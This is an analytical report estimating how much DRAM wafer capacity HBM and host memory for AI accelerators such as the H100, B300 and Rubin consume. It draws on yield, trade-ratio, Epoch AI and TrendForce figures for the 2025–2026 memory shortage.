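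Stacked dies also need room for the vertical connections between them, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). More than 1,200 signal wires run up an HBM stack, and the space for them makes each die about twice as large as a DDR die of the same capacity, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024), in *The Memory Wall*. Delivering power also requires TSVs, especially for refreshing the memory cells. In its HBM3E, SK Hynix placed power TSVs all around the die instead of in two groups. Patel and colleagues say this increased the number of power TSVs almost sixfold and cut one type of voltage loss by up to 75 percent.

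HBM4's doubled data connections make the die even larger, according to TrendForce (2025). Samsung made room for the extra vias by moving to a newer manufacturing process with smaller cells, so vias took up some of the saved area that could have held more bits. Designers could reduce the extra area by making the memory slower, but Micron HBM design engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni said at Hot Chips that Micron won't do that.

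### Dies that fail and stacks that fail

Memory makers lose more dies making HBM than making DDR5. Patel and colleagues think they lose more when they make the dies than when they stack them, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the top of a stack. New manufacturing processes also start with low yields. Only about half the dies Samsung made on 1c, the process it uses for HBM4, worked in 2025, although Ahmad and colleagues say the share has been rising.

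Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, and Micron sends only the passing dies to assembly. Taller stacks would hardly be possible without this step. If 90 percent of dies worked and a factory stacked them untested, only 28 percent of 12-Hi stacks would have twelve good dies. Testing first would limit the loss to the 10 percent of dies that are bad.

Testing can't prevent damage during stacking, and it can miss defects that appear later. In either case, one bad layer can spoil a stack of otherwise working dies. The table extends the earlier example of 99 percent per bond to other success rates and to 16-Hi stacks:

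| Success rate per bond | 8-Hi | 12-Hi | 16-Hi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

Going from 8-Hi to 12-Hi stacks of the same dies increases the wafer area per good gigabyte by about 4 percent if the yield of each bond is 99 percent, and by 13 percent if it is 97 percent.

The success rate per bond probably also falls as stacks get taller, because each die has to be thinner. HBM3E stacks had to fit within 720 micrometres, and JEDEC raised the limit to 775 for taller stacks. Even at 775 micrometres, a base die and twelve memory dies have less than 60 micrometres each on average, including the gaps between them. Patel and colleagues note that thin dies warp and break more easily. TrendForce expects the yield of the vias to become a critical bottleneck at 12 and 16 layers.

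Published yield figures vary a lot. SK Hynix said in 2024, when it was concentrating on 8-Hi stacks, that its HBM3E yield had almost reached the target of 80 percent. The hardware news site TweakTown reports earlier industry guesses of 60 to 70 percent. The investor newsletter Damnang gives 50 to 60 percent for 12-Hi stacks and over 90 percent for DDR5, but names no source for either. For HBM4, Micron has said only that its yield is improving faster than expected, according to the S&P Global analysis *Micron* (Otto, 2026).

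Some dies fail after the accelerator is in use. A single bad DRAM die can make the whole package unreliable, Sreeramaneni said in a talk partly transcribed in Fireside Alpha's *Hot Chips '26* (2026). HBM caused about 17 percent of the unplanned interruptions when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). Woo and colleagues count 419 such interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, so HBM caused about 70. At that rate, about 3 percent of the GPUs would have a memory failure each year. Even if every failure required a new accelerator, replacements would add only a few percent a year to the memory requirement.

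### Who gives which ratio

Micron said in its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) that, across the industry, HBM3E took about three times as much wafer supply as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same manufacturing process. It called this multiple the trade ratio and expected it to be higher for HBM4.

Micron gave the three-to-one figure twice in August 2026. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Sumit Sadana, a Micron executive, told investors that 100 bits of HBM3E take as much wafer area as about 300 bits of DDR5, and that the ratio would approach four to one by HBM4E. At Hot Chips, Sreeramaneni again said roughly three and, when asked whether newer products narrowed the gap, answered that it was "definitely not getting better". News reports of the talk often apply the ratio to HBM in general, but it compares HBM3E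 with DDR5.

Other estimates of the ratio range from less than two to four. The highest comes from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited unnamed industry experts, and TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) repeated it. Two lower estimates come from SemiAnalysis' comparison of densities and from Avril Wu of TrendForce, whose 2024 figures for die size and yield appear on TweakTown. Webb's *Five Fun HBM Facts* estimates manufacturing cost rather than wafer area.

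| Source | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, 2024 | about 3 | Wafers for the same bits, HBM3E and DDR5, same process |
| Sadana, in TrendForce, 2026 | nearly 4 | The same comparison for HBM4E |
| Commercial Times, in TrendForce, 2025 | 4 | Capacity for 1 GB of HBM and of standard DRAM; generation and process not given |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 1.85 | Die area only, HBM3 and DDR4 |
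| Wu, in TweakTown, 2024 | 1.7–2.1 | Die area and yield, HBM and DDR5, same process (calculated from Wu's figures) |
| Webb | 3.5–4 | Manufacturing cost, HBM3 and DDR5 |

The 1.85 ratio is low mainly because it leaves out yield. It is the density of SK Hynix's DDR4, 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, divided by that of its HBM3, 0.16. The company made both on its 1z process, but they belong to different product generations. DDR5 is probably slightly less dense than DDR4 because it has twice as many banks, so comparing HBM3 with DDR5 would give a somewhat lower ratio. Including yield would raise the ratio by more than that. If 90 percent of the ordinary dies work and 60 percent of the HBM dies end up in working stacks, the ratio rises to 2.8, close to Micron's figure of three.

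Wu's figures are harder to reconcile with Micron's. Wu estimated that an HBM die is 35 to 45 percent larger than a DDR5 die with the same capacity and process, and that its yield, including stacking losses, is 20 to 30 percent lower. Together, these figures imply that a gigabyte of HBM takes 1.7 (1.35/0.8) to 2.1 (1.45/0.7) times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5. Most of the disagreement is about die size, since SemiAnalysis finds that an HBM die is nearly twice as large. Micron makes both products and knows its own yields, but it also benefits when investors expect memory to stay scarce. The measured densities support a figure nearer to Micron's than to Wu's.

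The fourfold figure may refer to a newer generation of HBM, or it may compare different manufacturing processes. DRAM processes are named 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest (Micron calls the last three 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma). The electronics trade site I-Connect007 reported in 2024 that Samsung made its HBM3E on 1a, while SK Hynix and Micron used 1b. LPDDR5X holds 0.341 gigabits per square millimetre on 1a and 0.447 on 1b, 31 percent more. If DDR5 gains as much, and HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5 on the same process, then HBM on 1a takes about 3.9 times as much as DDR5 on 1b.

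Webb's cost ratio falls in the same range, but it can't be used to count wafers because it includes the cost of stacking, packaging and testing, which use no DRAM wafers.

### A higher ratio doesn't always mean more wafers

The trade ratio is relative to DDR5, and DDR5 itself gets denser with each new process. The wafers for a gigabyte of HBM depend on both:

Wafers per gigabyte of HBM = trade ratio ÷ gigabytes of DDR5 per wafer

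The ratio of DDR5 to HBM gigabytes per wafer can rise even if HBM needs no more wafers per gigabyte. Micron plans to make HBM4E on its 1-gamma process, which it says has 30 percent more bit density than 1-beta (transcript in MarketBeat, 2025). Suppose a 1-beta wafer gives 3,000 good gigabytes of DDR5. At a ratio of three, it would give 1,000 gigabytes of HBM3E. A 1-gamma wafer would then give 3,900 gigabytes of DDR5 and, at a ratio of 3.9, again 1,000 gigabytes of HBM4E. Each gigabyte of HBM would take as many wafers as before but displace 3.9 gigabytes of DDR5 instead of 3.

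Micron's HBM4 doesn't have this advantage, because Micron makes it on 1-beta, like HBM3E. If the ratio for HBM4 were 3.5, the same wafer would give only 857 gigabytes, and each gigabyte would take 17 percent more wafer capacity. Samsung, by contrast, went from 1a for HBM3E directly to 1c for HBM4, so its density could increase more.

People also confuse die size with wafer area per gigabyte. backlist's *HBM4E die size points to a memory supply bottleneck through 2030* puts a 32-gigabit HBM4E die at 145 to 150 square millimetres and infers that each generation uses more wafer capacity. It gives no source for the die size, but even if the estimate is right, the die would hold about 0.22 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.16 for HBM3, so each gigabyte would take less wafer area. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex* reports HBM4E samples with 48 gigabytes in a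 12-Hi stack, which is 32 gigabits per die.

Memory makers can therefore increase HBM output without new wafer capacity, and SemiAnalysis makes the same point about DRAM in general. But Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that DRAM density now takes ten years to double, which is only about 7 percent growth a year. If the trade ratio rises from three for HBM3E in 2024 to nearly four for HBM4E in 2027, it will have grown by 9 or 10 percent a year. If the ratio kept growing faster than density over several generations, the number of wafers needed per gigabyte of HBM would slowly rise.

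### Good gigabytes per HBM wafer

Memory makers don't usually publish how many gigabytes of HBM they get from a wafer, but the figure can be estimated from the size of a die, its capacity and the yield. An approximate formula for the number of dies, in millimetres and square millimetres, is:

Dies per wafer = wafer area ÷ die area − (π × wafer diameter) ÷ √(2 × die area)

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it has room for about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres. (The formula ignores the narrow strips where the saw cuts.)

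For the H100's HBM3, SemiAnalysis' density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre implies that a 16-gigabit die measures 100 square millimetres. The chip teardown firm TechInsights found 16-gigabit dies, made on the 1z process, in another Nvidia product of the same generation (*SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*).

The HBM3E in the B300 has 24-gigabit dies, as TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* confirms for Micron's version. LPDDR5X on the 1b process stores 0.447 gigabits per square millimetre. If an HBM die has half the density of ordinary DRAM, HBM3E would store about 0.22 gigabits per square millimetre, and each die would take up about 107 square millimetres. The estimate below uses 100 to 120 square millimetres, with 110 as the middle value.

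Micron's Hot Chips talk gives some indication of how much silicon HBM4 takes. Sreeramaneni showed a package with two GPUs and eight 12-Hi stacks, and said that memory made up about 90 percent of its silicon, more than eight times the area of the GPUs. This counts every layer of the stacks, which cover less area than the GPUs when seen from above.

ServeTheHome puts the area in the same example at over 12,000 square millimetres. Eight 12-Hi stacks contain 104 dies, including base dies. Each die therefore measures about 115 square millimetres if the 12,000 covers only the memory, or about 100 if it also includes the GPUs. Sreeramaneni also described each GPU as about the largest size a lithography machine can expose at once, which is 858 square millimetres. Dividing eight times the area of two such GPUs by 104 gives about 130 square millimetres per die. The drawing was only schematic, so the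 estimate can't be much more precise than 100 to 130.

The yield in the next table is the share of all dies on a wafer that end up in working stacks. The range for HBM3 uses HBM3E figures, from the older industry guesses up to SK Hynix's target of 80 percent. The low end for 12-Hi HBM3E is Damnang's 50 percent. The low end for HBM4 is about 45 percent, which is Samsung's 2025 die yield of 50 percent multiplied by an 89 percent chance of surviving stacking. The middle values are assumptions.

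| Memory | GB per die | Die area (mm²) | Yield (middle) | Good GB per wafer (middle) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 8-Hi | 2 | 100 | 60–80% (70%) | 900 | 770–1,020 |
| HBM3E, 12-Hi | 3 | 100–120 (110) | 50–80% (65%) | 1,130 | 790–1,540 |
| HBM4, 12-Hi | 3 | 100–130 (115) | 45–80% (60%) | 990 | 660–1,540 |

The ranges for HBM3E and HBM4 overlap almost completely, so these estimates don't show which gives more gigabytes per wafer. Both probably give somewhat more than HBM3, because their dies hold 50 percent more memory in only a slightly larger area.

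A wafer of ordinary DRAM at LPDDR5X's density on the 1b process would give about 3,350 good gigabytes at a 90 percent yield. Dividing that by the middle estimates of good gigabytes per HBM wafer gives a trade ratio of 3.0 for HBM3E and 3.4 for HBM4, in line with Micron's statements. Because the HBM3E die area was derived from the same LPDDR5X density, the agreement for HBM3E mainly suggests that a yield of about 65 percent is reasonable.

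The table leaves out the base dies. Until HBM4, manufacturers made these on a DRAM process too, so each stack of eight or twelve memory dies needed one more die from a DRAM wafer. If the base die is as large as the others and has the same yield, 8-Hi stacks take about 12 percent more wafers and 12-Hi stacks about 8 percent more. SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC, and Samsung makes its own on a logic process, so these no longer compete with DDR5 for DRAM wafers. Micron still makes its HBM4 base dies in-house.

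### Wafers for a million accelerators

The wafer columns below use the estimates of good gigabytes per wafer. The last column uses a trade ratio of three for the H100 and B300 and three to four for Rubin.

| One million chips | HBM (million GB) | Wafers (middle) | Wafers (range) | DDR5 displaced (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 89,000 | 78,000–104,000 | 240 |
| B300 | 288 | 255,000 | 190,000–360,000 | 864 |
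| Rubin | 288 | 290,000 | 190,000–440,000 | 864–1,152 |

One wafer supplies enough HBM for about eleven H100s, four B300s or three and a half Rubins. A Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but takes about 3.3 times as much wafer capacity, because a wafer produces more gigabytes of HBM4 than of HBM3. The difference between the B300 and Rubin is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. All the figures leave out packaging losses, which at a yield of 95 percent would add about 5 percent to both the wafers needed and the DDR5 displaced.

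The estimate of DDR5 displaced by the H100 is probably too high, because it uses Micron's ratio for HBM3E and the H100 uses HBM3. On the 1z process, a wafer of ordinary DRAM at SK Hynix's DDR4 density would yield about 2,200 usable gigabytes, compared with 900 for HBM3. At that ratio of about 2.4, a million H100s would displace closer to 195 million gigabytes of DDR5. The upper figure for Rubin, 1,152 million gigabytes, equals 18 million 64-gigabyte server modules, but it uses the ratio that Micron expects only for HBM4E.

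The ranking of chips by wafer use changes when scenarios are stated in H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents at FP8 would take about 89,000 wafers as H100s, 101,000 as B300s in racks and 33,000 as Rubins. At BF16, the Rubin figure rises to about 72,000. Building a million Rubins (not H100-equivalents) evenly over a year would take about 24,000 wafers a month, with a range of roughly 16,000 to 37,000.

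## The ordinary DRAM installed beside each accelerator

The estimate of 290,000 wafers for a million Rubins covers only the HBM. An accelerator also needs a server with at least one CPU, which has its own DDR5 or LPDDR5X memory, called host memory. The three HBM makers produce host memory too, so it competes with HBM for their wafers. In an H100 server, the host memory takes about as much wafer area as the HBM.

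### Host memory per accelerator

Nvidia's DGX H100 server has eight H100s and 2 terabytes of host memory, according to Nvidia's user guide. The memory comes in 32 plug-in modules, so each holds 64 gigabytes. The server has 256 gigabytes of host memory per H100, more than three times the H100's HBM.

The GB200 and GB300 racks have one Nvidia Grace CPU for every two accelerators. ServeTheHome lists up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X for Grace, or 240 per accelerator. This fits Nvidia's statement that its next CPU, Vera, can have 1.5 terabytes, three times as much as the previous generation. In *Which one-socket server CPUs solve memory capacity for retrieval GPU nodes?* (2026), Nvidia lists versions of the standalone Grace CPU with 120, 240 and 480 gigabytes.

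In the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, each Vera CPU also serves two Rubin accelerators. The board that holds all three has eight memory modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time*. At 192 gigabytes per module, each Vera has 1,536 gigabytes, or 768 per Rubin. The 36 Veras in a rack have 55,296 gigabytes in total. Nvidia calls this 54 terabytes, using 1,024 gigabytes per terabyte, while some analysts use 1,000 and call it 55.

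| System | Accelerators | Host memory (GB) | Host memory per accelerator (GB) | HBM per accelerator (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 8 | 2,048 | 256 | 80 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 17,280 | 240 | 192 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 17,280 | 240 | 288 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 72 | 55,296 | 768 | 288 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, after the reported cut | 72 | 27,648 | 384 | 288 |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | 1,536 | 384 | 288 |
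| HGX Vera Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 1,536 | 192 | 288 |

The last two rows come from Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet for smaller Rubin servers. In the eight-chip server, one Vera CPU serves all the accelerators, so each Rubin has only a quarter of the host memory that Nvidia announced for the NVL72. Nvidia also sells the eight-chip version for use with other companies' CPUs, in which case the server maker decides how much memory to install. Total HBM therefore depends only on the number of Rubins, but total host memory also depends on the server configuration.

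### What the CPU keeps in it

Host memory holds the operating system, the programs that feed data to the accelerators, and whatever else runs on the CPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the Vera CPU schedules work, directs KV cache data and runs the control software for AI agents. It also runs the simulated environments in which models practise during reinforcement learning.

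Operators increasingly use this DRAM to store KV caches that don't fit in HBM. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, a 128K-token conversation has a 42.9-gigabyte cache. A Rubin can read that cache from its HBM in about 2 milliseconds, but reading it from the Vera CPU's memory, which delivers at most 1.2 terabytes a second, takes at least 36 milliseconds. Doing so for every token would limit the user to about 28 tokens a second, even if no other user needed that memory. Operators therefore keep active conversations in HBM and move a cache to host memory when its user pauses.

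When the user returns, the accelerator copies the cache back. Recomputing it instead would take about two operations per weight for each token, or 18 quadrillion operations in total. A Rubin at its full FP8 speed would need about a second for this, not counting the attention step. Copying is roughly 30 times faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a comparison of the new rack with the GB300 version, names this kind of offloading as the main benefit of the link between CPU and accelerator, which is twice as fast as before.

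If host memory held nothing else, 768 gigabytes could hold 17 of these caches per Rubin, and 384 gigabytes could hold 8. Operators can send the rest to the flash storage that Nvidia is adding for idle caches. Flash is slower, but storing the data there uses no DRAM wafers.

### The reported cut to Vera Rubin

Until spring 2026, host memory was set to keep growing. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Begins Mass Production of 192 GB SOCAMM2 Memory* (2026) reports that SK Hynix had started mass production of the 192-gigabyte SOCAMM2 module. SOCAMM modules carry LPDDR5X, which manufacturers used to solder directly to the circuit board. Micron had announced a 256-gigabyte version, and Futurum Group's *Can Micron’s Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA’s CPUs Outperform?* notes that eight of them would give a CPU 2 terabytes.

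In June, TrendForce reported that Nvidia had decided to halve the SOCAMM capacity on each Vera Rubin board. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), the three memory makers' preliminary plans for 2027 would cover only about 60 percent of Nvidia's SOCAMM needs. Nvidia chose to ship more boards with less memory on each. If the 60 percent refers to the original design, halving the memory on every Vera would make the same supply enough for 120 percent of the CPUs Nvidia had planned.

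TrendForce News' *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity* (2026) reports that Nvidia may use 96-gigabyte modules instead of 192-gigabyte ones. Its source is a Wccftech article about an analysis by the Chinese brokerage GF Securities. CPU memory in the rack would fall from about 55 terabytes to 28, while HBM would stay at 20.7 terabytes. GF Securities gives both cost and scarce supply as reasons. It estimates that the LPDDR5X in a rack would cost about $1.2 million in the original design, $586,000 with half as much memory, and $293,000 with a quarter.

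TrendForce News also writes that memory would have made up 29 percent of a $2.1 million bill for the rack's components, compared with the 20 percent that Nvidia prefers. Those numbers can't all be right, because $1.2 million of LPDDR5X alone would be more than half of $2.1 million. The $2.1 million is probably the cost of the memory. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports a similar estimate from Morgan Stanley, with just over $2 million for memory out of $7.8 million in total. If memory does cost $2.1 million, halving the LPDDR5X would reduce memory's share to about 22 percent, and cutting it to a quarter would reduce the share to 19 percent. So if cost is the main reason for the cut, Nvidia may cut the LPDDR5X by more than half.

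Nvidia had not confirmed the cut on its product page by late November 2026. It still listed "up to" 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X per rack and up to 1.5 terabytes per board. For its example of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins, it listed up to 30 million gigabytes, again about 750 gigabytes per chip. Nvidia has changed other specifications since the reports appeared. For example, it lowered Rubin's HBM bandwidth, as Amir (2026) reported at the end of October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

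The unchanged figure of "up to" 54 terabytes is only weak evidence against the cut, since it also covers a rack with 28 terabytes. TrendForce repeated in August that Nvidia had made the decision, so the halved configuration is probably the usual one, though Nvidia may still sell racks with the full amount. The modules plug in, so they are much easier to change at a late stage than HBM, which is part of the accelerator package.

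Cloud companies and server makers also reduced the capacity of their ordinary server memory modules in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). Servers with other companies' accelerators may therefore also have less host memory than in older specifications.

### HBM and host memory together

Adding the gigabytes of HBM and host memory directly would understate the HBM's use of wafers, so the total has to include the trade ratio:

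DDR5-equivalent memory per accelerator = HBM × trade ratio + host memory

This counts a gigabyte of LPDDR5X as a gigabyte of DDR5. The two have similar cells and densities, so the error is probably small compared with the uncertainty in the trade ratio. The table uses a ratio of three for the older chips and three to four for Rubin.

| Accelerator | HBM as DDR5 (GB) | Host memory (GB) | Total (GB) | Added by host memory |
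|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in DGX H100 | 240 | 256 | 496 | 107% |
| B200 in GB200 NVL72 | 576 | 240 | 816 | 42% |
| B300 in GB300 NVL72 | 864 | 240 | 1,104 | 28% |
| Rubin in NVL72, as announced | 864–1,152 | 768 | 1,632–1,920 | 67–89% |
| Rubin in NVL72, after the reported cut | 864–1,152 | 384 | 1,248–1,536 | 33–44% |

The H100's older HBM3 has a lower estimated ratio, about 2.4, so its HBM counts as only 195 gigabytes and host memory adds 131 percent to the HBM-only figure. For the GB300, host memory adds only 28 percent, because each chip has 3.6 times as much HBM as the H100 and slightly less host memory.

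Vera Rubin reversed this. HBM capacity didn't change from the B300 to Rubin, but the original Vera Rubin design had over three times as much host memory per accelerator as the GB300. With the trade ratio unchanged at three, this would have raised the total by 48 percent. After the cut to 384 gigabytes of host memory, still 1.6 times the GB300's 240, the increase is 13 percent. If the trade ratio rose to four with Rubin, the increase would be 39 percent.

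The cut reduces the total for each Rubin by 20 to 24 percent without changing its HBM. For a million Rubins, it saves 384 million gigabytes of LPDDR5X. At the earlier estimate of 3,350 good gigabytes per wafer, host memory for those chips would take about 115,000 wafers instead of 229,000, in addition to the 290,000 for HBM. The real counts are probably lower, because SK Hynix makes its 192-gigabyte modules on the newer 1c process, which should fit more bits on each wafer.

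For scenarios stated in H100-equivalents, including host memory also makes the drop in memory from the H100 to Rubin larger. At FP8, the DDR5-equivalent total is 496 gigabytes per H100-equivalent for the H100, about 437 for the B300 and 141 to 174 for a Rubin after the cut. The total falls 65 to 72 percent from the H100 to Rubin, compared with 46 to 59 percent for HBM alone at the same trade ratios. Per unit of computing power, host memory adds least to the requirement for Rubin, the newest chip.

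These totals exclude servers without accelerators. Nvidia sells a separate rack with up to 256 Vera CPUs for running agents' code and tools, and recommends using it alongside the NVL72. At 1.5 terabytes per CPU, a full rack has about 393,000 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, as much as seven NVL72s in their original design. TrendForce expects these racks to be a major source of demand, and argues that the cut doesn't reduce Nvidia's overall need for memory. Installing one full rack for every ten NVL72s would add 546 gigabytes per Rubin, more than the 384 that the cut removes. With half the memory on each CPU, the rack would add 273.

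## HBM and DRAM supply in the shortage of 2025 and 2026

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron probably produced about 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of HBM in 2025, enough for roughly ten million chips with 288 gigabytes each. Output probably rose to about 4 exabytes in 2026 and may reach 6 in 2027. The companies don't publish these totals, so estimates have to start from their sales, their factory capacity or the size of the whole DRAM market, and these three methods give only roughly similar results.

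### Epoch AI's component model

Epoch AI's component model gives the most detailed public estimate of who uses HBM, covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. The model starts with the number of chips of each type that each company sold each quarter, which Epoch infers mainly from revenue.

Memory is assigned to quarters using the eight-week lag between packaging and sale, so about two-thirds of the HBM in chips sold in a quarter is counted in the previous quarter. For example, Amazon received an estimated 210,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2025. The HBM for 140,000 of them is counted in the fourth quarter of 2024, and the rest in the first quarter of 2025.

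Sales figures exclude chips made but not yet sold, so the next step is to add inventories. Nvidia's accounts for January 2026 list $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of this inventory to data center GPUs. It assumes that HBM makes up about half of the GPU raw materials and that 70 percent of the unfinished GPUs already have their memory. Companies value inventory at cost, so Epoch AI converts dollars to chips by dividing by the cost of making each chip. An H200 costs about $3,480 to make, so Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s account for over $2.4 billion of the finished goods.

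Epoch AI also counts chips that export rules made unsellable. After new American restrictions in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a GPU for the Chinese market. The write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips, all of which had used HBM. Epoch AI has no comparable inventory data for Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates how much memory those two companies took.

The last step calculates the dollar value of the HBM in the chips and divides it by the size of the total HBM market. Micron put that market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates the market for each quarter by dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share. These estimates rose from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, with a dip in early 2025. Epoch AI trusts the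 annual totals more than the quarterly ones because the market shares are also estimates.

This method is sensitive to the assumed price, because it measures total supply by actual revenue but estimates each designer's use by multiplying gigabytes by that price. If the true price were 10 percent lower, a calculated share of 90 percent would drop to 81 percent. Epoch AI accounts for this uncertainty by running the calculation many times with different prices, yields and inventories.

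### Who took the HBM

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM market | $18 billion | $35 billion |
| HBM used by the four designers | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| Their share of HBM | 66% | 90% |
| Nvidia's share of HBM | 46% | 69% |
| Their share of advanced logic wafers | 7% | 10% |
| HBM as a share of their spending on chip components | 55% | 60% |

By the last quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of HBM had reached 97 percent. Other Epoch AI publications put the designers' share of logic wafers slightly higher, at 11 or 12 percent, partly because those estimates are based on a longer assumed delay between making the logic die and shipping the chip.

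The difference between 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic wafers explains why memory became the harder limit. According to Epoch AI, a chip designer who needs more logic wafers can outbid phone and PC companies for them. Almost all the other bidders for HBM are also making AI chips, so when one designer gets more, it mostly leaves less for the others. CoWoS packaging was in the same position a year earlier. The four designers used 98 or 99 percent of it in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share fell to around 85 percent as TSMC expanded capacity.

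HBM's share of component costs also grew, from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the late 2025 share could be anywhere from 54 to 73 percent if all the cost estimates are off in the least favorable way.

TrendForce's independent estimates for the same four companies add up to 95 percent of the 2025 market, so the 90 percent figure is unlikely to be far too high. The 97 percent figure for the fourth quarter is less certain. Epoch AI assigns most of Nvidia's unfinished chips to that quarter, but Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so some of those chips must have received their HBM in 2026.

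Some of the third of HBM that didn't go to the four designers in 2024 went to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling before American export controls took effect at the end of December, so it wasn't all surplus. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. If these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks, they held about 112 million gigabytes and cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, at least half of the HBM that Epoch AI couldn't assign to the four designers in that quarter. Without those shipments, the designers' share for 2024 would have been about 73 percent. So part of the rise to 90 percent came from shutting out Chinese buyers, and part from the larger memories on chips like the B300.

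The stockpile held enough memory for 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, so Chinese companies could keep building accelerators in 2025 with memory from 2024.

### From dollars to exabytes

Converting the market's dollar value into gigabytes requires a price per gigabyte, and the available prices vary. Epoch AI uses $12 to $15 for the old HBM2E that went to China. TrendForce reports that the industry expects HBM4 to cost about $500 a stack, roughly 30 percent more than 12-Hi HBM3E. At 36 gigabytes per stack, that is about $14 a gigabyte for HBM4 and $11 for HBM3E.

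Epoch AI's own results imply a higher price of about $18 a gigabyte. Amazon took about 6 percent of the 2025 market, or $2.1 billion. With the lag included, this paid for the memory in about 1.2 million Trainium2s, at 96 gigabytes each.

| Price per gigabyte | HBM sold in 2024 (exabytes) | HBM sold in 2025 (exabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| $14 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| $18 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

### Checking against wafers and total DRAM

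Factory capacity gives a second estimate. TechPowerUp reported that TrendForce expected HBM to take about 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, or 14 percent of all DRAM capacity, which implies an industry total of about 1.8 million wafers a month. *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), from TrendForce's price-tracking service DRAMeXchange, puts HBM's share of the three large makers' wafers at 18 percent by the end of 2025. Applying that share to the same industry total gives about 320,000 wafers a month.

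Average capacity over 2025 would be about 285,000 wafers a month, or 3.4 million for the year. At the earlier estimate of about 1,000 good gigabytes per wafer, that would yield 3.4 exabytes. Actual sales were probably lower, because manufacturers can sell little of a product until customers approve it. Samsung, for example, was still waiting for Nvidia to approve its 12-Hi HBM3E in the second half of 2025.

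The third estimate starts from revenue for the whole DRAM market. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion at an average price of $1.90 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint Research figures in 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). Dividing revenue by price gives 105 billion gigabits, or about 13 exabytes. Shipments grew 4 percent from the previous quarter. If they grew at that rate in every quarter of 2025 and 2026, the industry shipped about 44 exabytes in 2025 and 52 in 2026.

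DRAMeXchange puts HBM at 8 percent of DRAM bits in 2025 and 9 percent in 2026, which would be 3.5 and 4.7 exabytes. These may be year-end shares, in which case the full-year totals would be somewhat lower.

DRAMeXchange's percentages also provide a check on the trade ratio. In 2025, HBM took up 18 percent of DRAM wafers and supplied 8 percent of the bits, so each ordinary wafer gave 2.5 times as many bits as an HBM wafer. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 give a ratio of 2.9. Micron's ratio of three is slightly higher, perhaps because it compares HBM with DDR5 made on the same process, while much of the world's ordinary DRAM is made on older, less dense processes.

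Three exabytes is a reasonable working figure for 2025. It is within the range of the dollar estimates and a little below the other two estimates, which are both probably too high. But if Epoch AI's implied price of $18 is right, the true figure is closer to 2 exabytes.

### Capacity by maker

The table's figures for late 2024 are TrendForce forecasts reported in Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. The 2026 figures are industry estimates reported in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026).

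| Maker | HBM wafers a month, end of 2024 | HBM wafers a month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 130,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| SK Hynix | 120,000–125,000 | 150,000–200,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | about 100,000 by year-end |
| Total | 270,000–275,000 | 400,000–500,000 |

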